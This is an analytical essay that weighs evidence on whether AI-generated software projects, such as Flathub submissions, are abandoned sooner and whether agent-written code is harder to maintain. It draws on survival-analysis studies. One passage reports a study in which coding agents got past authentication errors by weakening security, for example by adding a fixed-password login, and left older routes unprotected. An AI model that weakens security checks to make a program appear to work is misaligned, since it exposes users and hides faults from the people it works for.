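Shore's arithmetic applies only if programmers keep maintaining everything they write, and they can avoid that work by throwing a program away. Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, says that in 2025 code went from something people treasured and reused to something "disposable and regenerable". Her article calls for more engineering discipline, but her description fits the best argument for throwaway software. Someone who uses a model to produce a small converter in an afternoon may need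 it for only one job. Maintaining it for years would then be a waste of effort, and deleting it would be reasonable.

Software made for one person also has a different standard of success, because it doesn't need a second user. In *A desktop made for one*, Geir Isene describes replacing nearly every program he uses with his own, which Claude Code writes while he does other things. One set of programs, in assembly language, handles the screen and keyboard, and another, in Rust, provides the applications. He replaced the text editor vim, which he had used for 25 years. Apart from a chat program and the Firefox browser, he says, "Everything else is mine." If he abandoned these programs, only he would be affected, and he could go back to vim.

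Even when other people use a program, its author may not owe them anything. *Is This Project Still Maintained?* (2024), a blog post that predates most of this dispute, calls it a "delusion" that maintained open-source software comes with entitlements, such as an answer to every question and bug report. On that view, an author who gives away a program and then stops working on it has wronged nobody, and the users still have the code.

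These defences work best for software that its author keeps private or publishes with a clear warning. Someone who installs a note-taking program from a store may put years of notes into it, and generating a replacement won't help much if the new program cannot read the old files. Quick scripts used to be easy to recognise, but an AI model can give an afternoon's work a polished website, thorough documentation and a neat icon, so a stranger may not realise that its author never planned to maintain it. Holwerda's complaint that abandoned projects leave "everyone else to clean up their mess" is fair in those cases, but rather harsh on people like Isene. Authors could avoid most of the trouble by writing "I made this for myself and may stop at any time" at the top of the page.

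### The facts that would change people's minds

Some of this disagreement would survive any amount of evidence. If Holwerda values programming as a human art, a low abandonment rate gives him no reason to welcome machines into it. Likewise, someone who thinks volunteers owe strangers nothing will not mind a high one. But people on all sides also rely on factual claims, and could be wrong about them:

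- **Do authors abandon AI-generated projects sooner than comparable ones?** If not, Reichel is right that little has changed, and reviewers' main grievance is the number of submissions. If they do, effort really was a useful signal and stores need a replacement for it.
- **Is AI-written code harder to maintain?** Holwerda says that its own authors cannot follow it. Balter's experience suggests that agents can make upkeep cheaper, at least for someone who already knows the program. Shore's condition turns on which of them is more typical.
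- **Have AI tools produced much software that people want?** The more good programs there are among the AI-generated ones, the more a ban costs users.
- **Do AI-written operating systems contain copied code?** Holwerda's refusal of 1 July depends on this more than on anything Paterakis counted. Proof of copying would also trouble those who judge projects individually, since a developer cannot take responsibility for code that belongs to someone else.
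- **How quickly can a reviewer tell whether the author understands the code?** If a short conversation is enough, stores can afford to judge each case, and Linuxiac reports that Flathub kept its restrictions on automated submissions when it lifted the ban in October. If it takes hours, the careful developers will keep paying for the careless ones.

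## Whether AI-generated projects are abandoned sooner than others

An abandonment rate of 73% is high for a collection of projects that is a few months old, though it would be fairly ordinary for one that is several years old. OMG! Ubuntu described the abandoned Flathub applications as having existed for only a few months. The case that AI-generated projects are abandoned early therefore depends more on how quickly Paterakis's 88 stopped than on how many of them there were. It is harder to tell whether AI is the reason, because no known study follows whole AI-generated projects alongside comparable ones. The base rate, meaning the share of similar projects that fail whether or not AI wrote them, has to come from research on other software, most of which predates coding agents.

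### Projects that are still active at the count

Some projects are still active on the day of a count. Treating them as permanent successes makes projects look more durable than they are, as with Flathub's most recent submissions. Leaving them out is worse, because it removes the projects most likely to last longest and leaves only abandoned ones to study.

Statisticians call a project censored if it is still active when a study ends, because they know only the minimum time it lasted. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a project that starts one month before a study ends and continues to change daily long afterwards. Recording its lifespan as one month would be wrong, so survival analysis counts it as active for that month and then removes it from the calculation. This matters a great deal in practice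 because about 62% of the Python projects in the paper were still active when observation ended.

The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here S(t) is the estimated probability that a project lasts longer than *t* months. For each month *i* in which at least one project stopped, dᵢ is the number that stopped and nᵢ is the number that were active and under observation just before. The expression in brackets is the share that got through that month, and ∏ means multiplying these shares for every such month up to *t*.

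In an invented example, developers submitted ten projects to a store on different dates. Two projects stopped after one month, two after two months and one after four. The other five were still active when counted, two at one month old, one at three months and two at six months.

| Month | Active and observed (n) | Stopped (d) | Share getting through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
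| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 53% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 36% |

The number of projects under observation falls from ten to six after the first month because two had stopped and two were too new to have data for month two. By month four, two more had stopped and the three-month-old project was no longer counted.

By a simple count, five of these ten projects (50%) were abandoned, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 64% stop within six months. Averaging only the five abandoned projects gives a lifespan of two months, although the estimated chance of survival doesn't drop below one half until month four. Few projects are left by then, so one more failure would change the result a lot.

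The method assumes that young projects will behave as older ones did at the same age. This is doubtful at Flathub, because reviewers applied a stricter rule after the May ban, so the youngest projects counted may differ in quality from the older ones.

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied 28 tools for testing whether machine-learning models cope with altered or hostile inputs. On 21 January 2026, 22 of the tools had gone 180 days without a commit, one was archived (its owner had made it read-only) and five were active. Counted this way, 79% were inactive, which is higher than Paterakis's figure. Yet when Owotogbe and colleagues applied the Kaplan–Meier method to the 27 tools that were not archived, they estimated that 92% last beyond their first year, half last longer than 40.6 months and about 30%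 last five years. A set of projects can therefore have a higher abandonment rate than Flathub's even though nearly all of them were developed for at least a year, so Paterakis's percentage is hard to interpret without the ages of his 120 projects.

### How long a silence counts as abandonment

Owotogbe and colleagues used a limit of 180 days, but other researchers have chosen very different ones. Robinson and colleagues mention an older study that counted a project as dead after two months with fewer than two changes in each. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) used a limit of one year without commits. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) used a limit of two years without a release (a finished version that the developer publishes for others to use).

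The length of inactivity used to define abandonment can greatly change the result. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, tried different limits on about 18,000 pieces of scientific software. Every project counted as abandoned with a one-month limit, compared with 44% with a 36-month limit.

Short limits on inactivity wrongly count some projects as abandoned because volunteers take long breaks. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, measured the gaps between commits by the main developers of popular projects. At some point, 62% of these developers had gone more than three months without a commit and then come back, 41% had done so after more than six months, and 18% after more than a year. The projects' histories run for years, giving each developer many chances to take a long break, so the chance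 that a particular three-month gap is only a pause is lower than 62%. The figures are still a strong reason not to treat a hobby project as abandoned after a single three-month gap.

Paterakis is very unlikely to have used a long inactivity limit. He made his count by early July 2026, so a 180-day rule would have included only projects that had been inactive since early January or before. He may have relied on other evidence for some projects, such as a notice from the author, and he could count deleted projects as abandoned without any time limit.

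Waiting longer before counting a project as abandoned does not prevent every mistake. Coelho and Valente emailed the developers of popular projects that had been inactive for a year, and 17 of the 118 who replied, or 14%, said they were still maintaining them. One was preparing a new version elsewhere to avoid disrupting the main copy of the code. If Paterakis misjudged the same share of the 88 projects he counted as abandoned, about 76 were abandoned, or 63% of the total.

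Malviya Thakur and colleagues also tracked 12,570 projects that counted as abandoned in August 2023 because they had gone six months without a commit. Of these, 2,984 (24%) later showed new activity. They examined 750 of the 2,984 closely, and the most common outcome, at 32%, was revival followed by another decline. Another 11.5% of the apparent revivals were only automated updates or a single burst of changes. The 750 were better known than most, so obscure projects may do worse. As a rough guide, if 24% of Paterakis's 88 projects also revived, the abandonment rate at Flathub would fall to 56%, and some of the revived projects would soon lapse again.

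### Base rates from before coding agents

Two more studies give base rates for abandonment. In *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020) trained a machine-learning model to recognise unmaintained projects from their commits, problem reports and contributors, rather than using a fixed time limit. In *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot followed repositories from four programming communities, including WordPress and the statistics language R.

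| Study | Projects | Rule for abandonment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avelino and colleagues | 1,932 popular GitHub projects with at least two years of history | All main developers gone for a year | 16% abandoned at least once; 41% of those revived |
| Coelho and colleagues | 5,783 popular GitHub projects with at least two years of history | Judgement of a trained model | 49% unmaintained; 16% of the rest lapsed within a year |
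| Ait and colleagues | 1,127 repositories | Inactivity | Over half inactive within four years |
| Hasan and colleagues | 403,048 Java libraries | No release in two years | About 25% in the first year; 40–48% by the end of the second |
| Malviya Thakur and colleagues | 18,247 scientific programs | Six months without a commit | 64% abandoned |

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from Avelino and colleagues. They identified the smallest group of developers whose departure would leave each project in serious trouble, and counted the project as abandoned when everyone in that group had left. The size of this group, called the "truck factor", was one in more than half of the projects. New developers, usually just one, later took over 128 of the 315 abandoned projects. Nobody had taken over the other 187, about 10% of the sample.

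This method would be nearly useless for the programs in Paterakis's count. Avelino and colleagues regarded a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the repository's most recent one. In a program with only one author, these are the same commit, so the method could never classify the author as gone. They also removed 677 repositories in which more than half of the files were added in the first few commits, because this usually means that a project has moved from another site and lost its earlier history. The same filter would remove an AI-generated program that its author uploaded all at once.

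Reichel cited Coelho and colleagues in his comment under Holwerda's post. They report that half of the projects lasted more than about 50 months, and that 38% of Java projects and 79% of Ruby projects had survived after four years. All of these figures cover only the 2,856 projects that the model had classified as unmaintained, and leave out the 2,927 that were still active. Leaving out active projects is the mistake that the Kaplan–Meier method is meant to prevent, and it would be wrong to conclude from these figures that 62% of Java projects are abandoned within four years.

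The 49% also overstates how many projects were abandoned. When Coelho and colleagues surveyed developers of some of these "unmaintained" projects, the most common answer, from 41%, was that the project was finished and that they would still fix important bugs. Only 31% said they had given it up, and about 6% described it as stalled or in limbo. If those answers are typical, around 18% of the 5,783 popular projects were abandoned in the ordinary sense. The survey supports Reichel's point that a quiet repository, like some of his own, may be finished rather than abandoned.

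### Why popular libraries are a poor comparison

Most of this research starts with popular projects. Avelino and colleagues took the 500 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of "likes") in each of six groups of programming languages, and Coelho and colleagues took the 10,000 with the most stars overall. Both then required two years of development. In the second study, this excluded 2,810 repositories that had less than two years between their first and last commits. Some of these were just young, but the rule also excluded any project that had been abandoned early.

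Both samples therefore included only projects that had survived the period when abandonment is most likely. Suppose that 60 of 100 new projects are abandoned in their first two years, and that 16% of the remainder are abandoned each year after that. A researcher who studies only projects with at least two years of history will report an annual rate of 16%, which is correct for those projects but much too low for new ones. In their 2017 survey, Coelho and Valente said they left out projects that had failed before attracting attention because those failures had little impact. But that description fits most of the programs in Paterakis's count.

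Popular projects also stop for different reasons than new ones. In the 154 explanations Coelho and Valente collected, 30 developers cited a stronger competitor, 21 said nobody needed the project any more and 16 cited outdated technology. These problems usually take years to develop, so they are unlikely to explain why an application is abandoned after four months. Lack of interest (30) and lack of time (27) apply better to new projects. Only seven developers blamed code that was hard to maintain, the cause Holwerda proposes, but their software predated coding agents.

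The two groups also differ in team size. *Cheating Death* (Ali, Parlett-Pelleriti and Linstead, 2020), whose analysis Robinson and colleagues repeated, covered popular Python projects over 165 months. About 60% of projects with more than 20 authors survived to the end, against about 20% of the rest. The paper also calculates that the smaller teams ran 19 times the risk of abandonment, which is hard to reconcile with its survival curves, since they imply a risk about three times as high. Even a "small" team in this study could have 20 people, whereas a note-taking program with one developer has nobody to carry it on if that developer loses interest.

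A library, meaning code that other programs use, also has the advantage that its users are programmers who will have trouble with their own software if it stops working. Developers who rescued abandoned projects told Avelino and colleagues that they did so mainly because they used the software themselves. A Pomodoro timer with a handful of users, none of whom can program, is unlikely to be rescued this way.

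### Closer matches for a new, small project

Hasan and colleagues' study of Maven, the main public repository for Java libraries, is the most helpful of the five studies here because it follows each year's new libraries from their first release, without selecting them by popularity. Of the libraries published from 2015 to 2021, between 21% and 27% were abandoned in their first year.

The "first year" seems to mean the calendar year the library appeared, since the figure for 2014 matches the number that had stopped by that December. A library published in June would then have had only about six months to be abandoned, and one published in November only a few weeks. The Flathub projects had a similar amount of time. Over a full twelve months the rate is a little higher, with 122,007 libraries, or 30% of the whole set, abandoned less than a year after their first release. Including recent libraries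 lowers this figure, because none published after early September 2022 could yet have gone two years without a release.

The abandonment rate was 73% within months at Flathub and 25–30% on Maven, but the real difference is probably smaller. Hasan and colleagues excluded about 178,000 libraries because they were less than a year old or had only one release, and developers who publish once and never return are the closest Maven equivalent of the people Paterakis was complaining about. Even if all those libraries had been abandoned immediately, a far too pessimistic assumption, Maven's first-year rate would still be below 60%.

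The difference between the two rules also makes Flathub look worse, because two years of silence is much stronger evidence of abandonment than a few months. Hasan and colleagues found that only 6.6% of libraries had ever gone more than two years between releases. But the two-year rule would count a library as abandoned even if its developer kept working on it without releasing anything.

The scientific programs that Malviya Thakur and colleagues studied are closer to the projects Flathub rejected in how little known they are. The abandoned ones had a median of nine stars, compared with 1,714 for the unmaintained projects that Coelho and colleagues used to train their model. Their abandonment rate of 64% is not far from Paterakis's 73%, and the six-month limit is closer to whatever limit he used. Reichel could fairly cite this as a sign that most small projects fail, whoever writes the code.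 But some of these programs were already years old when the study counted them, and a researcher who writes a simulation for one article has a reason to stop working on it once the article is published.

None of these samples consists of new applications built by lone hobbyists, and good figures for such projects are missing. OMG! Ubuntu's writer has covered new Linux software for about 16 years and remembers many projects that were launched with enthusiasm and later neglected. These recollections are useful evidence that the problem is old, but they don't provide an abandonment rate.

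Together, the studies suggest that the projects reviewers tagged at Flathub did stop sooner than most new software. The most likely alternative explanation is that Paterakis used a very short time limit and counted many pauses as abandonment. But a short time limit would have to account for a large gap, and it cannot account for the projects that their developers deleted.

### Studies of AI-generated projects

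Early studies of AI-generated software use samples that are unsuitable for measuring how long projects last. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examines 335 GitHub repositories whose creators describe them as vibe-coded. To keep out abandoned and trivial projects, it excludes archived repositories and those with fewer than five stars. That is sensible for a study of testing habits, but a study of abandonment would need to count the abandoned projects.

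The same paper explains why a fair sample is hard to assemble. Developers may not mention AI in their commits, or may commit generated code under their own names. Even when researchers can recognise AI-written code, they may not be able to tell whether the developer vibe-coded the project or used AI as an assistant in an ordinary, careful process. Asking for self-declared projects avoids these problems but misses developers who don't disclose their AI use, and those who are embarrassed about a program may also be quicker to abandon it.

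*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that almost 96% of the repositories it studied contained more than 5,000 lines of code, and that developers had typically produced them in short, intense bursts. Counting a project as abandoned after a set period without commits is unfair to such projects. Someone who writes code by hand every weekend and is still halfway through would rarely go three months without a commit, but someone who generated the whole program in ten days may have nothing left to add. A researcher who applied the same limit to both groups would therefore find more "abandonment" among the AI-generated projects even if their developers were equally willing to fix bugs. It would be fairer to check whether each developer responds to bug reports.

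*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) comes closest to a side-by-side comparison. It compares code by AI agents with code by people in the same repositories, but it measures how long individual lines last before someone changes them, not whether projects are abandoned. Lines in an abandoned program may survive indefinitely because nobody is changing them.

### What a comparison group of 120 would show

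Suppose that somebody checked another 120 Flathub submissions, from the same months and by the same rule, whose authors had written the code by hand. How different would their abandonment rate have to be? The usual margin of error for the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with 120 projects in each group, is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/120 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/120)

If 60 of the handwritten projects (50%) were abandoned, the difference from Paterakis's 73% would be 23 points, with a margin of error of 12 points. The true difference would then probably be between 11 and 35 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. If 78 (65%) were abandoned, the difference would be 8 points with the same margin. The true abandonment rate for AI-generated projects would then probably be between 3 points lower and 20 points higher than for handwritten ones, so nobody could say with confidence which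 group lasted longer.

The difference would be clear only if no more than 73 projects in the handwritten group (about 61%) were abandoned. A difference of 8 points could still be real and important, but 120 projects are too few to establish it. A researcher would need about 480 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

Undisclosed AI use could cause a comparison to understate the difference in failure rates between AI-generated and handwritten programs. If a third of the supposedly handwritten programs were secretly AI-generated and failed at the AI rate, a true difference of 23 points would shrink to about 15. The understatement would grow as more developers used AI without saying so.

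Even a clear difference in abandonment rates would not show what caused it. For example, authors who submit a program after less than a week's work might abandon 80% of their projects, and those who have worked for more than a month 40%, whatever tools they use. If 100 of the 120 AI-generated projects came from the first group and 20 from the second, 88 (73%) would be abandoned, as in Paterakis's count. If 30 of the 120 handwritten projects came from the first group and 90 from the second, 60 (50%) would be abandoned. The 23-point gap would then come entirely from how long authors had worked before submitting.

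Holwerda could reply that AI makes the haste possible, since few people can write a complete application by hand in under a week. That is a fair point, and an overworked reviewer may not care which explanation is right. But it matters to a developer who has spent three months on an AI-generated program. In this example, her project is as likely to last as a handwritten one, and a reviewer can infer almost nothing about it from the 73% figure.

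## Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

Paterakis's figures do not show why developers stopped working on the 88 abandoned projects. Holwerda mainly blames unmaintainable code, but the developers may never have cared much about their programs, or the programs may already have done the one job they wanted.

Each explanation would leave a different history. If bad code was the obstacle, the author must have tried to change it and got stuck, so the repository should show failed fixes and unanswered bug reports before the commits end. An author who didn't care would stop once the novelty wore off, without those failed attempts. Authors whose program already did what they needed might stop just as suddenly but would keep using it. The projects that stopped right after submission fit Holwerda's account worst, because their authors hardly tried to maintain them, though some might have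 given up because they could not make changes that Flathub's reviewers asked for.

Commenters on Holwerda's post gave examples of all three. A professional developer wrote that chatbots had left their team with a codebase "filled with things people don't really understand". Another reader said that people who are not developers now generate apps just to see what a prompt produces. A system administrator with almost 30 years' experience generates programs for immediate personal needs and then wants to "move on, not deal with bug reports". This person found that AI tools tend to put code on GitHub and publish releases even when nobody else is meant to use it, and now keeps everything on a server at home. That explanation is weaker for Flathub, since someone who submits a program to an app store presumably wants other people to use it.

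The causes can also combine, because a small difficulty is enough to make someone who barely cares about a project abandon it. But Holwerda's explanation depends on AI-written code being unusually hard to maintain, which researchers have studied.

### How long agents' code lasts in established projects

The most detailed study, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source repositories to find out whether code from coding agents is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. GitClear, a company that analyses code, had reported that developers were revising or reverting a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread.

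The data came from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests up to August 2025, with 932,791 from five agents but only 6,618 from people. Rahman and colleagues kept repositories that had both kinds, and dropped those without a licence, a release or a second contributor, along with the smallest and least active. This left 1,470 merged pull requests from agents and 1,332 from people. The team followed each added line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until 31 December 2025, so every line could be followed for at least five months. The main analysis leaves out third-party libraries and automatically generated files, because projects replace those in bulk.

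AIDev attributes a pull request to an agent if the agent's name appears in the branch, in the account that opened it or in a co-author line. None of these proves who wrote the code, so the team inspected 325 of the agents' pull requests. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person made them all in 6%, and both made some in 22%. The rest were unclear. Excluding the pull requests that turned out to be human work hardly changed the main result. It is harder to check whether the "human" pull requests contain undisclosed AI-written code.

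By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's. Every pull request counts equally in these figures, because a few enormous ones would otherwise determine the result. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests, in which one adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches again. The share of short-lived code in that project is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

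The study uses a hazard ratio to compare how quickly the two kinds of code change. The hazard is the rate at which commits change lines that have survived up to a given moment, and the hazard ratio is the rate for agents' code divided by the rate for people's code. If commits change 10 of every 1,000 surviving human lines in a certain week, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means that they change 8.3 of every 1,000 surviving agent lines that week. A ratio above 1 would mean that agents' code changes sooner.

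The team estimated the ratio with a Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × log(1 + lines) + β₃ × log(1 + files))

In this model, h(t) is the hazard for a line *t* days after merging, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard in that line's repository. "Agent" is 1 for an agent's pull request and 0 for a person's, while "lines" and "files" measure the size of the pull request. The hazard ratio is exp(β₁). Each repository has its own baseline, so the model compares agents' code only with people's code in the same project. If the ratio stays constant over time, the share of agents' lines that survives equals the share of people's lines that survives, raised to the power of the ratio. For example, when 65% of people's lines survive, a ratio of 0.83 gives 0.65^0.83, or 70%, for agents.

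The main estimate was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93, so agents' code lasted somewhat longer than people's. The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days. The advantage came from GitHub Copilot (0.75) and OpenAI's Codex (0.69). Code from Devin, an agent that its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer, lasted about as long as people's. Claude Code and Cursor had ratios well above 1, but they had only 31 and 44 pull requests, so this could easily be chance. When every line counted equally, the overall ratio was 0.91 and the study could no longer establish a difference.

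*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by the same team, tests how much such decisions matter by running 88 versions of the comparison. For the four agents other than Devin, the agents' code lasted longer in 24 of 44 versions, changed sooner in one, and showed no clear difference in 19. For Devin, there was no clear difference in 40 of 44. These results are fairly strong evidence that projects do not rewrite agents' code unusually fast, but weaker evidence that it lasts longer.

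This is only weak evidence against Holwerda. A line may stay unchanged because it works, because it belongs to a part of the program that rarely needs changes, or because developers don't understand it well enough to risk changing it. The studies also count how often developers change a line but don't measure how long each change takes.

### How much repair agents' code needs

Bug fixes are a better sign of trouble than changes in general. Rahman and colleagues sorted the later commits by the words in their messages and found a slightly higher share of fixes for agents' code, a difference that could be chance. Three other teams also compared agents' code with people's:

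- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026.
- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether 6,774 merged agent pull requests later needed a fix.
- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests and reported results for each agent separately.

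| Study | Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits changing the code that were fixes | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests that the project later reverted | 6.1% (Codex only) | About twice as many |

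Xia and Miller found that projects changed or removed agents' code and people's code at similar rates overall, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 that chance could explain. When they counted only corrective work (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals), the ratio rose to 1.49, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.12, so agents' code needed more repair. An automatic scanner also gave agents' code 1.14 times as many security warnings per line, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Kraishan, however, found agents' code less likely than people's to contain suspicious security patterns such as passwords written into the program.

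Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers identify repairs. A developer may label a commit "fix" when it only tidies the layout of the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* used three language models to classify 5,303 commits, and their labels matched human judgments much better than keyword rules did. After correction for the models' errors, repairs made up about 24% of the changes to agents' code and the same share of the changes to people's code. When the paper applied Xia and Miller's method to its own data, the hazard ratio for repairs was 0.68 with keywords and 1.37 with the language models' labels, and neither differed clearly from 1.

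That doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose sorting closely matched a human check of 100 commits and whose data extend five months later. Agents' code probably needs somewhat more fixing, at least in some projects. But even in Xia and Miller's study, 96% of the agents' lines went six months without a bug fix. If agents were producing "entirely unmaintainable gibberish" in these projects, the difference would probably be far larger.

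Agents also do some of the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work came from the agent that did the work. Xia and Miller report that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which counted every kind of change, found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code.

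*Echoes of AI*, an experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), tested more directly how easy the code is to change. Its 151 participants were nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other participants, who developed it further without AI. They found no systematic difference between code written with AI and code written without it. This is good evidence that AI assistance need not make code harder for the next person to change. But the people who wrote the code were mostly professionals working on an existing application, and the researchers warned that developers might still generate too much code or stop thinking it through.

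Some evidence suggests that maintenance problems build up over time. Xia and Miller cite a study of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, which eventually slowed the projects down. In Xia and Miller's own data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of agent-written code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit in the following month was a repair. Neither result shows that developers abandoned their projects, though such problems might lead an impatient solo developer to do so.

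### Code that nobody reviewed

Most of these studies describe code that established projects had accepted, which is very different from a typical rejected Flathub submission. All the repositories in *Will It Survive?* had at least 500 stars. Those that Xia and Miller studied had 70 human contributors on average, and named an AI tool as co-author in about 170 of 2,270 commits. In such projects, an agent adds code to a structure that people designed, and a maintainer can refuse the worst attempts. At Flathub, according to OMG! Ubuntu, reviewers were reading large amounts of code that the submitters had not read.

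Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared it with the share of pull requests that the project had merged without review. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points merged without review. This implies that the ratio would be about 75% higher in a project that reviews nothing than in one that reviews everything. The interval for that estimate runs from 1% to 204%, so the effect could be tiny or very large. The ratio covers changes of every kind, including improvements. Six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

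This supports the suspicion that unreviewed code causes more work, but it doesn't show how much worse a completely unreviewed application would be. The comparison may also be biased the other way, because *Will It Survive?* covers agents from before August 2025, while many of the tagged Flathub authors probably used newer, better ones.

### Tests and security in vibe-coded projects

Tests help developers maintain code by showing whether a change has broken something, which is especially useful when they don't understand the code well enough to predict what the change will do. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* found tests in 52.8% of 335 self-declared vibe-coded projects. That is well below the roughly 90% among popular projects, but close to the 57.0% in a control group of ordinary repositories with similar languages, ages, sizes and star counts. The 4.2-point difference from the control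 group could be due to chance.

Vibe-coded projects seem to be about as well tested as other small projects, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The study's minimum of five stars probably removed most of the dead projects, which may have had fewer tests. The control group also probably includes AI-assisted projects. The paper cites an estimate that over 75% of new GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026, so the study may mostly compare people who call their work vibe-coded with people who do not.

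The share of projects with tests rose from 18.2% among those begun in February and March 2025 to 72.2% among those begun in October and November 2026. One possible reason is that agents now write tests to check their own work without being asked. An author may therefore have tests without knowing what they cover, and the study did not assess the quality of the tests.

The applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* are closer to what Holwerda has in mind. The researchers found 9,041 programs in which an AI agent had made the first commit and produced at least 90% of both the commits and the code. The median program had 8,254 lines in 100 files and a history of 8.39 days. A program that reaches that size in that time grows by nearly 1,000 lines a day, which is a lot for one person to read carefully.

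The researchers then examined 200 of these programs running on the public internet. AI tools searched for weaknesses, and two people checked each one that remained after automatic screening. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and found at least one in 91% of the programs. The study had no comparison group of handwritten applications, so it is unclear how much worse than usual this is. Nearly all the programs in the collection were web applications, in which faulty logins and access controls are a bigger danger than in a desktop timer or a music player.

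How the faults arose is more relevant to maintenance. In 110 cases an agent had applied a security rule in one part of a program but not in others. One agent added a key check for new requests but left 11 older routes into the program unprotected. In another 100 cases an agent had removed an obstacle by weakening security, for instance by adding a login with a fixed password to get around an authentication error. Together these cases make up 18% of the vulnerabilities. One would expect such faults when somebody keeps asking for changes to code they do not read. Because the program still appears to work, its author might not notice them. They are a serious problem for users, but they do little to explain why an author would give up.

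### Whether people understand code that AI wrote for them

Holwerda's explanation depends on the person as well as the code, since someone who requests a program may still not understand it, even if the code is clear. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a website. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot and had to write the code themselves or adapt general examples. The agent users completed the website more accurately but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked.

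All the students then had to extend their websites without the agent. Those who had used it did not score much higher than the others, so they lost most of their earlier advantage. But they did not do clearly worse either, which they should have if poor understanding had made their code unmanageable. The websites were small and new, and the students could program, so someone with an 8,000-line application and no training might have had much more trouble. Students also understood their code better when the agent had written it more simply, which suggests that the tools could reduce the problem.

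All 33 developers interviewed for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they have written. Nine said it usually feels more like a stranger's code. Yet when they rated the code from the experiment they had just done, their scores were only slightly lower for generated code, and about half reported no difference. People can be wrong about how well they understand something, so the students' test results are stronger evidence than these ratings.

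Developers can maintain code they understand poorly, but the work is slower. Programmers often have to learn code that other people wrote, and an experienced developer can learn a generated program in the same way. Poor understanding is a bigger obstacle for beginners, and Flathub's reviewers thought they were dealing with beginners.

The best objection to Holwerda's argument is that a beginner who can't follow the code can still ask the agent to change it, provided the agent can follow it. But *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code too. When the agent fails, a beginner who relies on it has few other options, since they may not be able to tell whether its next attempt is any better.

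### Maintenance costs over several years

Nobody has yet measured what it costs to maintain vibe-coded software for three to five years. The term dates only from February 2025, and when Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Vibe Coding* in August 2026, they had about 17 months of evidence. They found that researchers had rarely checked whether early claims still held. They also suggested that AI tools help with new code but help less or even hinder work on mature codebases, and noted that no study had been designed to test this.

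The missing years matter for the 32 projects that Paterakis found alive and for any company that depends on generated code, but much less for the 88, many of which stopped within weeks or months. If Michels and colleagues are right about new code, the developers of those projects quit when AI tools should have been helping them most, so boredom is a more likely reason than bad code. Holwerda could answer that a program that reaches 8,000 lines in eight days has the problems of a mature codebase before it is a month old.

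## Whether AI tools have produced more useful software

Holwerda's question about where the good new software is covers far more than 120 Flathub submissions, so answering it requires other evidence. Sneddon (2026), who writes for OMG! Ubuntu, liked the question and answered it for Linux in *Flathub's AI slop ban looks like it was the right call*. Besides the timers and note-taking programs, he had seen wrappers around AI models that run on the user's own computer, and 20 music players that resembled garbled copies of Amberol, an existing player. He had seen hardly anything complex or new. In his view, vibe coding makes it easier to turn an idea into an application but doesn't make it easier to come up with the idea.

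Both writers conflate how many programs developers release, how many people use them and how good the programs are. Releases have risen sharply since 2025, but use of the new programs has barely risen, at least in the app stores. The evidence on quality is limited and mixed.

### New releases since 2025

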